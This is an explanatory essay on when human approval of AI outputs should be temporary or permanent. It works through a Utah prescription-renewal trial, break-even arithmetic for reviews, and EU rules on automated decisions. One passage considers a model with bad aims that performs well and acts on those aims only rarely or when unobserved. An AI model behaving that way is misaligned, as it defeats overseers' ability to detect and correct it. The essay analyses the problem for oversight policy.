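# Requiring human approval of AI outputs: when it should be temporary and when permanent

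## What it means to require human approval

An approval requirement is a rule that an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system may not take effect until a named person, the reviewer, has accepted it. Many laws, professional rules and software products impose such a requirement. The output may be a prescription, a letter refusing a benefit, a rejection of a job applicant or a command that a coding tool is about to run.

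People often call this arrangement a "human in the loop", but the phrase has more than one meaning. In an undated article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim point out that people use it both for supervising a model's training and for intervening in individual outputs once the system is running.

### From output to effect: a prescription renewal

Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025, describes the renewal process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture, compares them with the patient's record at Surescripts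 (a network that holds prescription and dispensing data), and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each of the AI's decisions to renew a prescription before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. The decision takes effect when the prescription is sent. Until then, the physician can cancel a mistaken renewal, with some delay. Once it is sent, the pharmacist may hand over the tablets and the patient may swallow them. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every refill order.

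The physician can stop only the mistakes that the information on the screen reveals. A dispensing record lists what the patient collected and when. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a full medical record might also include a hospital note showing that another doctor has stopped the drug, or show failing kidneys, which matter for the diabetes drug metformin. Without that record, a physician can review a request carefully and still approve a wrong renewal. Approval also does not help when the software produces no output. If the software cannot read the label or match the name, it sends the patient to a technical support address instead of a physician.

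### Four forms of human involvement

Approval is narrower than "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor its operation and output and intervene when they judge it necessary. An organisation could meet that definition without anyone approving an output. Four different arrangements share the same few names, and the Utah renewals contain a version of each.

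| Form | When the person acts | If nobody acts | In the Utah renewals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before effect | Before each output takes effect | Nothing happens | First 250 patients |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | While the system runs | The output takes effect | Roughly the pharmacist's position: the renewal arrives marked as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a physician |
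| Checking every output afterwards | After each output has taken effect | Errors stand | Next 1,000 patients |
| Checking a sample | After some outputs have taken effect | Errors stand, and most outputs never get a check | 5–10% of renewals each month from then on |

The third column shows most of the practical difference. When reviewers are overloaded, outputs wait under an approval requirement but go through under monitoring. Approval can therefore prevent the first harm from a faulty system, provided the reviewer recognises the fault.

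Because nothing happens until someone approves, requiring approval can do harm even when the system is right. A patient waiting for a prescription renewal to be approved may run out of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate of around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with patients not taking their medication as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing medication, including forgetfulness and price, so slow renewals can account for only part of it. Where delay does lasting damage, waiting for approval is not a safe default.

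Monitoring works when problems develop slowly enough for a person to notice them before they cause harm. Gaube and colleagues describe the monitor's job as signal detection, in which the person looks for cues that something is wrong and accumulates evidence until it justifies stepping in. The time between the first visible cue and the harm therefore limits what a monitor can prevent. Someone watching a system send letters can stop it after the third bad one, but by then three people have already been sent bad letters. Monitoring also requires long periods of passive watching, which people do badly.

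Checking every output afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, though it can sometimes cut it short. How much this helps depends on what the affected person can get back. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how couriers and drivers who work through apps can lose their income overnight when a platform deactivates their accounts. A check the next morning can restore the account, and the platform could pay for the lost shift. Some harms from renewing a prescription for apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, are irreversible. A physician who checks the renewal a day later can tell the patient to stop taking the tablets, but cannot undo a bleed inside the skull. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah office proposed asking patients on apixaban about bleeding and interacting painkillers before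 each refill, and having a physician review any case with a worrying answer before the renewal goes out.

Checking only a sample of outputs protects individuals least. Suppose a system issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them are wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 10, and a 10% sample still has about a 35% chance. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the 5% sample will contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread errors but a poor way to find a rare, severe one. These figures assume that the person checking recognises every error in the sample, which is generous. Sampling and full checks afterwards can still prevent the next error of the same kind, because someone can retrain the system, narrow its scope or switch it off.

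When the harm is irreversible, only approval, or a monitor with enough time to act, protects the person affected, while the other two forms protect people who might be harmed later.

Authorities differ on whether checking a sample of outputs counts as human review. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) accepts sampling for repetitive batch work such as reading scanned text. For significant decisions about people, the British data protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), rules out ad hoc spot checks because some people's decisions would get no human involvement. The two positions are compatible because an agency processing scanned forms cares about the overall error rate, while a person refused a benefit by a machine cares whether that particular decision was correct.

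### Reviewers' mistakes, overrides and rubber-stamping

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, approving a wrong output or stopping a right one. In the prescription case, the physician might approve a renewal for a patient whose other medicines now make the drug dangerous, or might refuse an appropriate renewal of a blood pressure tablet and leave the patient without it. Mistaken approvals get most of the attention because approval requirements exist to prevent harm from wrong outputs. But both kinds of mistake need to be counted to judge a reviewer, who could avoid every mistaken approval by refusing everything, or every mistaken refusal by approving everything.

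A reviewer overrides an output by rejecting or changing it. The output may have been right, so an override is not necessarily a correction. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. Their most demanding goal is for the person and system together to do better than either alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them. The two often occur together but have different causes. A reviewer who has one afternoon to get through 400 cases may rubber-stamp them while trusting the machine very little. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, gives a typical case. Software marks applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the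 reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button each time.

Rubber-stamping also predates AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a covering clinician in ordinary primary care often works through a queue of refill requests with limited attention to each patient's recent tests. The office concedes that there is little precise national data on how thorough these reviews are, and it has an interest in the comparison because it runs the programme. But the comparison matters when judging an approval requirement, because the alternative to an AI system with a hurried reviewer may be a hurried clinician with no AI system.

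Approval requires more than a name on a document. Under the Utah agreement, the state's licensing division gives up certain enforcement powers against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. Oregon, by contrast, asks that the reviewer should be able to say honestly before release, "If this is wrong, it's on me."

### Where people must approve now

Rules that call for human approval, or something close to it, already cover very different kinds of work:

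- In public administration, Oregon has required documented human review of AI outputs, including approval of their release, since June 2026.
- In employment, the EU's Platform Work Directive stops platforms from suspending workers' accounts by automated decision alone, as Gonçalves (2026), in *UE muda hoje as regras para estafetas e motoristas*, reports, although all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write it into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.
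- In health care, US state and federal laws reserve prescribing to licensed professionals, and Utah had to waive some of its own rules before Doctronic could start.
- For weapons, the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous systems calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than approval of each strike.
- For courts, the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human one.
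- Among software agents, coding tools commonly ask the user before they run a command or change a file, and the user can often switch the question off.

The platform rules also show how easy it is to confuse the forms. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists a right of access to human review of significant decisions. A worker who invokes that right after a decision gets a later check, whereas a ban on purely automated suspensions requires a person to be involved before the decision is made.

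### Temporary safeguard or permanent control

Anyone who sets up an approval requirement has a reason for it, and the reason determines whether the requirement should ever end.

Human approval is a temporary safeguard when it is required because of the system's present limits. If physicians check Doctronic's prescription renewals because nobody yet knows how often the software gets them wrong, they would no longer have that reason to check once there was good evidence that it makes fewer errors than physicians do. Approval is a permanent control when the reason for requiring it would remain even if the system improved. For instance, someone may believe that a judge must answer personally for a prison sentence, however accurate the software is.

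One way to tell a temporary approval requirement from a permanent one is to ask whether the people who made the rule would still want a person to approve the system's outputs if it made no errors. If they would not, the requirement is a temporary safeguard. "Temporary" describes the reason for the requirement, not how long it lasts. A temporary safeguard may last for decades if the system does not improve or nobody measures its performance, and a legislature can repeal a permanent control next year.

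The test is hard to apply because people give both kinds of reason for requiring the same approval. Utah's AI office treats the physician's approval as a first phase. The Utah Medical Board (2026), in a letter objecting to the programme, calls overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", which suggests a permanent requirement. But the clinical reasons it lists are adjusting doses, watching for side effects and new drug interactions, and making sure the medicine still works. A system could in principle come to do these tasks as well as a physician. If these are the board's only reasons, they support only a temporary requirement, despite its wording. If the board also believes that a licensed person must answer for every prescription, no trial result could settle whether to remove the requirement.

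Many rules requiring human approval do not state whether the requirement is temporary or permanent. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) lists accuracy, safety, accountability and ethical decision-making in one sentence as the purpose of keeping people in the workflow. A better AI system could provide the accuracy, but it is much less clear that it could provide the accountability. Oregon's earlier interim guidance had already barred staff from using generative AI output without human review, and the June policy made that review a standing rule with no expiry date or condition for ending it. If an Oregon manager had solid data in 2029 showing that staff review no longer made AI-drafted letters more accurate, the manager could not tell from the policy whether the review had served its purpose or whether accuracy had only ever been part of that purpose.

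## Which reasons for approval can expire

A reason for requiring approval can expire if it would no longer apply once the AI alone made fewer harmful errors than the AI with a reviewer. An organisation can check whether that point has been reached by measuring the harmful errors made under each arrangement. If the reason would still apply, no accuracy figure can show that approval is unnecessary. Asking whether people would still want approval of a system that made no errors also separates temporary safeguards from permanent controls in principle, but the comparison is more practical because every real system makes some errors.

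The test compares the AI alone with the AI plus its reviewer, not with a person working unaided. Suppose software issues 1,000 prescription renewals and 20 of them are wrong. The reviewer stops half of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. Ten wrong renewals get through and about ten patients lose a renewal they should have had, so there are about 20 mistakes with the reviewer and 20 without. If the software improves until only 5 renewals are wrong, while the reviewer's rates stay the same, there are about 12 mistakes with the reviewer and 5 without.

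Those totals treat both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If a wrong renewal does ten times the harm of a wrong refusal, the reviewer is worth having until the software's errors fall to about 2 in 1,000. Either way, a reviewer who helps this year may do net harm in a few years without getting any worse at the job.

### Reasons that evidence can end

Catching errors is a reason that can expire, because it no longer applies once reviewers cause more harm than they prevent. Human review of some older tools may already have passed that point. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate, and concludes that human review seems generally to increase net error rates. Some of its evidence is weaker than that conclusion. Differences between judges' sentences grew sharply after the US Supreme Court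 made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, but such differences aren't necessarily errors. The probation studies concern scores that predict reoffending, so they don't show whether an agency's staff in 2026 improve letters drafted by a language model.

Approval can also be a way of gathering data on a new system, as with the first 250 patients in Utah. This reason ends when the data are in, whatever they show. If physicians found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the software could still have an error rate of 1.2%, which would produce a clean run of that length about one time in twenty. If they found 30 mistakes, they would have learned a good deal about the software, and any case for continuing approval would rest on catching errors. A physician who read the outputs the next day would also learn about as much, so the need for data justifies approval before the outputs take effect only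 when combined with a worry about harm in the meantime.

Doubt about a model's values is harder to resolve. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally gives human oversight priority over the model's other aims because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This priority has a loose time limit. As quoted by Shany in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Claude should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI "during the current phase of development". The phrase gives no date or measurement that would mark the end of that phase. The passage covers oversight of a model's dispositions as well as its actions, and it does not require anyone to approve individual outputs.

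A low error rate would not remove this doubt, because a model with bad aims might do ordinary work well and act on those aims only rarely, or only when nobody was likely to notice. Thousands of correct outputs are therefore weak evidence that a model's aims are good. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Until such methods exist, this reason for oversight remains. It is a weaker reason for approving outputs one at a time, because a reviewer could easily pass a harmful output that looked normal. Testing the model, and keeping the power to retrain it or shut it down, address the doubt more directly.

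### The claim to be judged by a person

Some people would object to a machine deciding their case even if it were more accurate than any official. European law partly supports them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious consequences for them.

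The argument for such a right is that anyone who refuses a person a benefit or sends them to prison is exercising power over them. That person therefore has an interest in putting their case to someone who can understand what the decision would mean for them and respond to reasons the rules did not foresee, and who must take responsibility for the answer. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which they think critics of human judgment overlook when arguing that machines would decide better.

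Huq considers the grounds for a right to human review and rejects them all. Some people value taking part in a decision for its own sake. Huq replies that an official who sizes up a claimant in a few minutes can be more humiliating than a machine, and that the wish for a human listener may fade as people get used to automated decisions. Others want to give the decision-maker reasons. Huq's example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious official looked into it. A right to human review would help people like Taylor, but people with false stories would use it too, and officials cannot reliably tell them apart. People with more money or education would probably appeal more often. Huq would rather correct the data for everyone, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated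 machine decision", made by a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards.

These arguments are strong against the practical grounds for human review, which could expire anyway, but weaker against the claim that people are owed a human judge regardless of the result. Huq admits having no complete response to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on treating them as responsible equals who take part. Huq also keeps machines away from decisions with an ethical component, but on the technical ground that machine learning could not make such decisions in 2020 or in the foreseeable future. That limit could lapse, and the technology has changed a great deal since Huq wrote.

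Other scholars also doubt the right. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the motives for it, from accuracy to dignity, concludes that it has "failed on all counts", and calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually prefer decisions by AI. If so, support for the right could disappear. That would matter because advocates of new human rights have relied on broad political support as well as moral argument, as Shany (2023) found. But the relevant evidence would then be about what people want after thinking it over, which error rates don't measure.

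Even if the claim is sound, approval may not satisfy it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee signs or revises each recommendation, and the state hopes to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spends five minutes approving a draft has hardly judged the claimant. The claim also belongs to the person affected, who might prefer a quick answer. A right to ask for a human hearing before the decision takes effect would satisfy the claim better than requiring a human to approve every ruling.

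### Political authority over force

When a state kills people, it acts in the name of its citizens, who have a claim that someone they can remove or prosecute made the decision. Making a targeting system more accurate does not give it the authority to act in their name. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision but allows a possible exception for lethal drones, on practical grounds. Full automation makes each strike cheaper, so keeping a person involved might hold down the number of strikes. Huq limits the exception to cases where human involvement would not seriously harm the war effort, and a country facing a faster automated enemy would say that it does. Commanders might then approve an operation's targets and limits in advance and leave the individual strikes to the system. The hard question is whether that still counts as a human decision, and improving the system's accuracy would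 not settle it.

Governments have made several statements about permanent human control, but few are binding. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that people must keep control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons (The White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement has no expiry date and does not depend on how good AI becomes. It also has no procedure or means of verification, and it does not specify how far AI may shape the warnings and options given to the person who decides.

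The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and vaguer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). It is unclear whether the understanding covers all military decisions or only major ones, and a person can be "involved" without approving anything. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As Bessent describes it, the understanding contains nothing that either country could check.

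On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham extended the call for human control beyond weapons, saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will put AI at the top of the agenda for its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which amounts to monitoring with the power to intervene. None of the four requires approval before an output takes effect. The compact is still only a proposal.

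One of Burnham's reasons for requiring approval was that AI might soon improve itself in ways that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling, a danger that better methods might one day remove. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which would hold however safe the technology became. Only this second reason supports the word "always", while the concern about control fits Anthropic's "current phase" better.

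### Accountability, skill, jobs and repeated errors

Four other reasons are disputed. Each has a goal that would still matter if the AI performed better alone than with a reviewer, but requiring approval may be a poor way to achieve it.

One reason to require approval is **accountability**, because people harmed by a decision need someone who can explain it, put it right and face consequences for it. A named person could do all of that afterwards, and the best candidate may be the official who chose the system. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation in advance. Such a right helps only if the later review is good, and Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that Article 22 comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality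 of a review. Prior approval can also weaken accountability, because reviewers may take the blame for a machine they did not choose. A responsible official and a working appeal seem enough when a remedy can undo the harm, but an explanation afterwards is worth much less if the harm is permanent.

One reason to require approval is to keep people able to do the work if the system fails. Approvers still see the cases, but reading a finished answer is different from working one out. A hospital could have some doctors handle some cases unaided each month, then test whether they did better on unaided cases than colleagues who only approved outputs. If they did, the need to preserve skill would be a reason to require regular practice instead of approval.

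**Protecting jobs** remains a reason to require approval however accurate AI becomes, because greater accuracy does not help the people it replaces. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on human medical judgment. Its members have work at stake as well as views about patient care, and a regulator should weigh those two interests separately. Approval may protect few jobs anyway. If AI really cut the time a Nevada referee spends on a ruling from three hours to five minutes, the referee could issue 36 rulings in the time one used to take. A government that wants to protect workers' incomes can do so more directly through staffing rules, retraining or income support.

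**Repeated errors.** Individual clinicians make different mistakes, whereas a fault in one widely used model can affect every similar case. A system that makes ten scattered errors in 1,000 outputs a month has the same average error rate as one with a 1% chance each month that a faulty update makes all 1,000 wrong. An unreviewed AI system could therefore make fewer errors on average than a reviewed one and still carry an unacceptable risk. Huq notes that centralisation also lets developers correct a bias for everyone at once. Human approval helps if reviewers recognise the fault and tell one another about it, but otherwise each may approve the same error. Because sampling detects widespread faults quickly, an organisation could instead release outputs in small batches and have someone check a sample before releasing the next batch. Repeated errors justify requiring approval of every output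 mainly where even the first batch could do irreversible harm.

### Green's objection and the case for better reviews

Most of these reasons assume that reviewers can do what the rule requires. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that they mostly cannot. Green collected 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings, and sorted them by the kind of oversight they required. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

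Green then compared these demands with research on how people use automated advice. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing. Officials with discretion often reject good advice and accept bad advice. None of the policies that called for meaningful input defined it precisely, and the research gave little reason to think that its usual components, such as explanations of the machine's output, improve decisions.

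Green's more serious charge is that these rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias, but let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to affect any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion is the main protection against the errors that worried the court. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

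Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in writing before adopting it. Some uses would be banned, including, in Green's view, police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is, given the stakes. A trustworthy system could make decisions that need little discretion mostly or entirely by itself, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy, people would decide alone. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the system would be used only if research showed a benefit.

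If people and the system would work together, the agency would have to show that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

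Green accepts that governments can probably improve reviews through better design, for instance by asking people to record their own answer before they see the machine's, but thinks design cannot solve the whole problem. Judging the output of a system that predicts better than you do is harder than making your own prediction, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Many policies also require both consistency and discretion, so nobody can say what a successful review would look like. Even a perfect reviewer would only make an unjust system harder to oppose. More accurate facial recognition, for example, can still expand surveillance.

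The reply works better for some tasks than for others. Checking can be easier than deciding when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as a patient's full medical record. Green cites one study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The conflict between consistency and discretion is a real problem in sentencing, but much less of one when a pharmacist checks for dangerous drug interactions. Better design does not fix injustice in the system's purpose, so that part of the objection stands.

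The reply doesn't defeat Green's proposal either, because an agency that believes it has designed a good review can run the trial and publish the result. A busy council could still rubber-stamp a long technical report as easily as a caseworker could rubber-stamp a letter. But repeating the trials after launch would show when a reviewer had stopped helping, which is the evidence needed to end a temporary requirement.

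The table shows the result of the expiry test for each reason. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, suits only rules whose reasons can lapse.

| Reason for approval | Does it lapse? | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching errors | Yes | The AI alone does less harm than the AI with a reviewer, counting wrong refusals and delays |
| Gathering data on a new system | Yes | Enough checked outputs to estimate the error rate, whatever the result |
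| Doubt about a model's values | Yes, in principle | Reliable methods for showing how a model will behave when nobody is checking; everyday accuracy is not enough |
| Claim to be judged by a person | No | No performance result; the person affected may waive it, or the public may stop supporting it |
| Political authority over force | No | No performance result; only a political decision to delegate the authority |
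| Accountability | Disputed | Proof that people get explanations, remedies and a responsible official just as reliably without prior approval |
| Keeping human skill alive | Disputed | Tests showing that regular unaided practice preserves skill at least as well, or a backup that makes the skill unnecessary |
| Protecting jobs | Disputed | Evidence that approval saves few jobs, or that other measures protect workers better |
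| One error repeating across every case | Disputed | Trials showing that batch release, sampling and a way to halt the system contain a fault before it does serious harm |

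## Choosing which outputs need approval and what counts as a real review

When the purpose of approval is to catch errors, an organisation can estimate whether the errors caught are worth the cost of catching them. Reviewing outputs pays, on average, when

*e·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *e*)·*r·B*

The left side is the loss that a review prevents. The AI is wrong at rate *e*, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong outputs (the catch rate), and each wrong output that takes effect causes a loss *L*. The right side is the cost of the review. Checking each output costs *c*. The reviewer also stops a share *r* of the correct outputs (the false rejection rate), and each one stopped causes a loss *B* from delay or a lost benefit.

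### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's software settles small claims and gets 2% of them wrong, with an average loss of $2,000 per error. A clerk reviews each claim for ten minutes, at a cost of $8, and catches 60% of the errors. The clerk also wrongly stops 1% of the correct settlements, each of which costs $200 in rework and delay.

The review saves 2% × 60% × $2,000 = $24 per claim. It costs $8 plus 98% × 1% × $200, or about $10, so the insurer gains about $14. If the software improves and nothing else changes, the gain shrinks, reaching zero when *e* falls to (*c* + *r·B*) / (*d·L* + *r·B*), which here is 10 / 1,202, or about 0.83%.

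Suppose the software still gets 2% of claims wrong but the clerk catches only 10% of the errors. The review then saves $4 but costs about $10. At this error rate, the clerk has to catch about a quarter of the errors for the review to break even. A review requirement can therefore stop being worthwhile because the AI makes few errors or because the reviewer catches few of them. The insurer should consider ending the review if the AI makes few errors, but should first try to fix it if the reviewer is missing too many.

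A quick glance can pass the test and still be a poor choice. If a two-minute look costs $1.60 and catches 10% of errors, it saves $4 at a total cost of about $3.60. That nets around 40 cents a claim, while the full review nets $14.

The insurer can calculate most of *c* from its payroll, but it should also include the cost of making claimants wait. If waiting costs each claimant $5, the break-even error rate rises from 0.83% to about 1.25%. The insurer needs to test the catch rate and false rejection rate separately, because reviewers leave no record of the errors they miss.

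### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule does not account for rights. Its left side counts only errors, so *L* cannot include a right to a human judge that applies even when the machine is correct.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the insurer bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong settlement and customers bear the rest, the insurer will treat *L* as $200. The review then saves it $2.40 per claim, so it won't pay $8 for one. This is one reason for legislators to require reviews that companies would not choose to buy.

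**Rare catastrophes** also make the arithmetic useless, because their probability is too small to measure from ordinary records. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss adds $100 to the expected loss from each output, more than double the $40 that the insurer expects to lose from ordinary errors before any review. But even 10,000 outputs without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance as high as 3 in 10,000, which would add $30,000 per output. A reviewer's catch rate on everyday mistakes is also weak evidence of whether the same person would recognise a catastrophic one. For these cases it makes more sense to base the approval decision on how bad the worst outcome would be.

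The rule also treats outputs as separate events, so it doesn't account for **correlated errors**, in which one fault affects many outputs. Reviewers may miss the same cases that confuse the software, which would make *d* lowest where it matters most. The rule can also undervalue review because it ignores what the developer learns from reviewers' corrections, which could prevent errors in later outputs.

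### Choosing by stakes or by reversibility

The simplest way to limit an approval requirement is by subject. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, covers fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. It excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions" that don't materially influence anyone's access to an opportunity or service, and gives routine scheduling and customer service triage as examples. The EU's AI Act likewise lists high-risk uses.

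A list like this is easy to apply because staff know before the software runs whether they need a reviewer. But a single category can include both trivial and serious outputs. Customer service triage is usually routine, but the software could send a message about a gas leak to the billing queue. Colorado also leaves out tools that only summarise or organise information for a person without producing a score, ranking or similar inference. A summary that omits an applicant's best job could affect the decision as much as a low score would.

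*L* is lower when errors can be reversed. If the insurer can recover 80% of a wrong payment, the loss per error falls from $2,000 to $400, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.83% to about 4.1%. The clerk's review then costs more than it saves when the software gets 2% of claims wrong. Checking the payments later might catch the errors for less.

An organisation should call a decision reversible only if someone would notice an error, a remedy exists, and the affected person could manage in the meantime. It can often make a decision more reversible. For example, it could hold payments for two days, or give a worker notice of a suspension and time to object before it starts. This protects people only if they see the notice and can act on it, but it may be cheaper than reviewing everything.

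### Choosing by confidence or by outcome

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, which lets an organisation send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. Suppose the insurer's software improves until it gets 0.5% of claims wrong overall. Reviewing every claim would then lose about $4 per claim. But if the tenth of outputs with the lowest confidence scores has an error rate of 4.1% and the rest 0.1%, reviewing only that tenth gains about $39 per claim reviewed. In 1,000 claims with five errors, the clerk would read only 100 files and see about four of the errors.

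This works only if low-confidence outputs are wrong more often than the rest. If the low-confidence tenth had the same 0.5% error rate as the other claims, the insurer would lose about $4 on every review. Software can also give wrong outputs high confidence scores, especially for kinds of cases it has rarely processed, so the insurer should also have someone check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. The confidence score doesn't measure how much harm an error would cause, so a high-confidence output may still need approval if an error could kill someone.

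Some laws protect people only after an adverse decision. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) says the state's right to meaningful human review covers adverse decisions in certain situations. The argument for this limit is that people who get what they asked for rarely want a second review, and that skipping those cases saves a lot of work. Suppose a benefits agency's software grants 800 applications and refuses 200, with 20 mistakes in each group. Reviewing only the refusals takes 200 reviews instead of 1,000, and a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes would correct 12 wrongful refusals.

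Nobody would review the 20 wrongful grants, though. That may be acceptable for a small benefit, but it would be a bad way to review prescriptions, where wrongful approval is the dangerous mistake, or decisions that put other people at risk, such as clearing a driver after a complaint about violence. Reviewing only adverse decisions also saves reviewers little work when most people are turned down, as when 250 people apply for one job and 249 are rejected.

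An organisation can combine these choices. Outputs whose errors would be severe and irreversible should all be reviewed, regardless of confidence. If the aim is to respect people's claim to be judged by a person, adverse decisions are the natural ones to review. The organisation can group all other outputs by stakes and confidence and apply the break-even rule to each group, because an average across all of them would hide the groups where review is most useful.

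### When European law counts a decision as human

Several laws exempt decisions that involve a human. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, restricts only "solely" automated decisions, which gives companies a reason to claim that a person was involved. Courts and regulators have had to work out when to believe them.

Article 22 doesn't define human involvement, but European data protection authorities explained what counts in guidelines adopted in 2018. The reviewer must do more than make a token gesture, must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Without such a reviewer, a company can make the decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the affected person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the affected person obtain human intervention, express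 a view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general answer, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe the applicant a useful explanation, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked.

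After the SCHUFA judgment, a bank employee's signature on a refusal doesn't necessarily make it a human decision. The court did not say how heavily the bank must rely on a credit score for the rule on automated decisions to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. But frequent agreement doesn't prove that employees follow the score without checking it, because a careful loan officer would also agree almost every time with a score that was almost always right. A careful officer does more work before agreeing than one who rubber-stamps the score.

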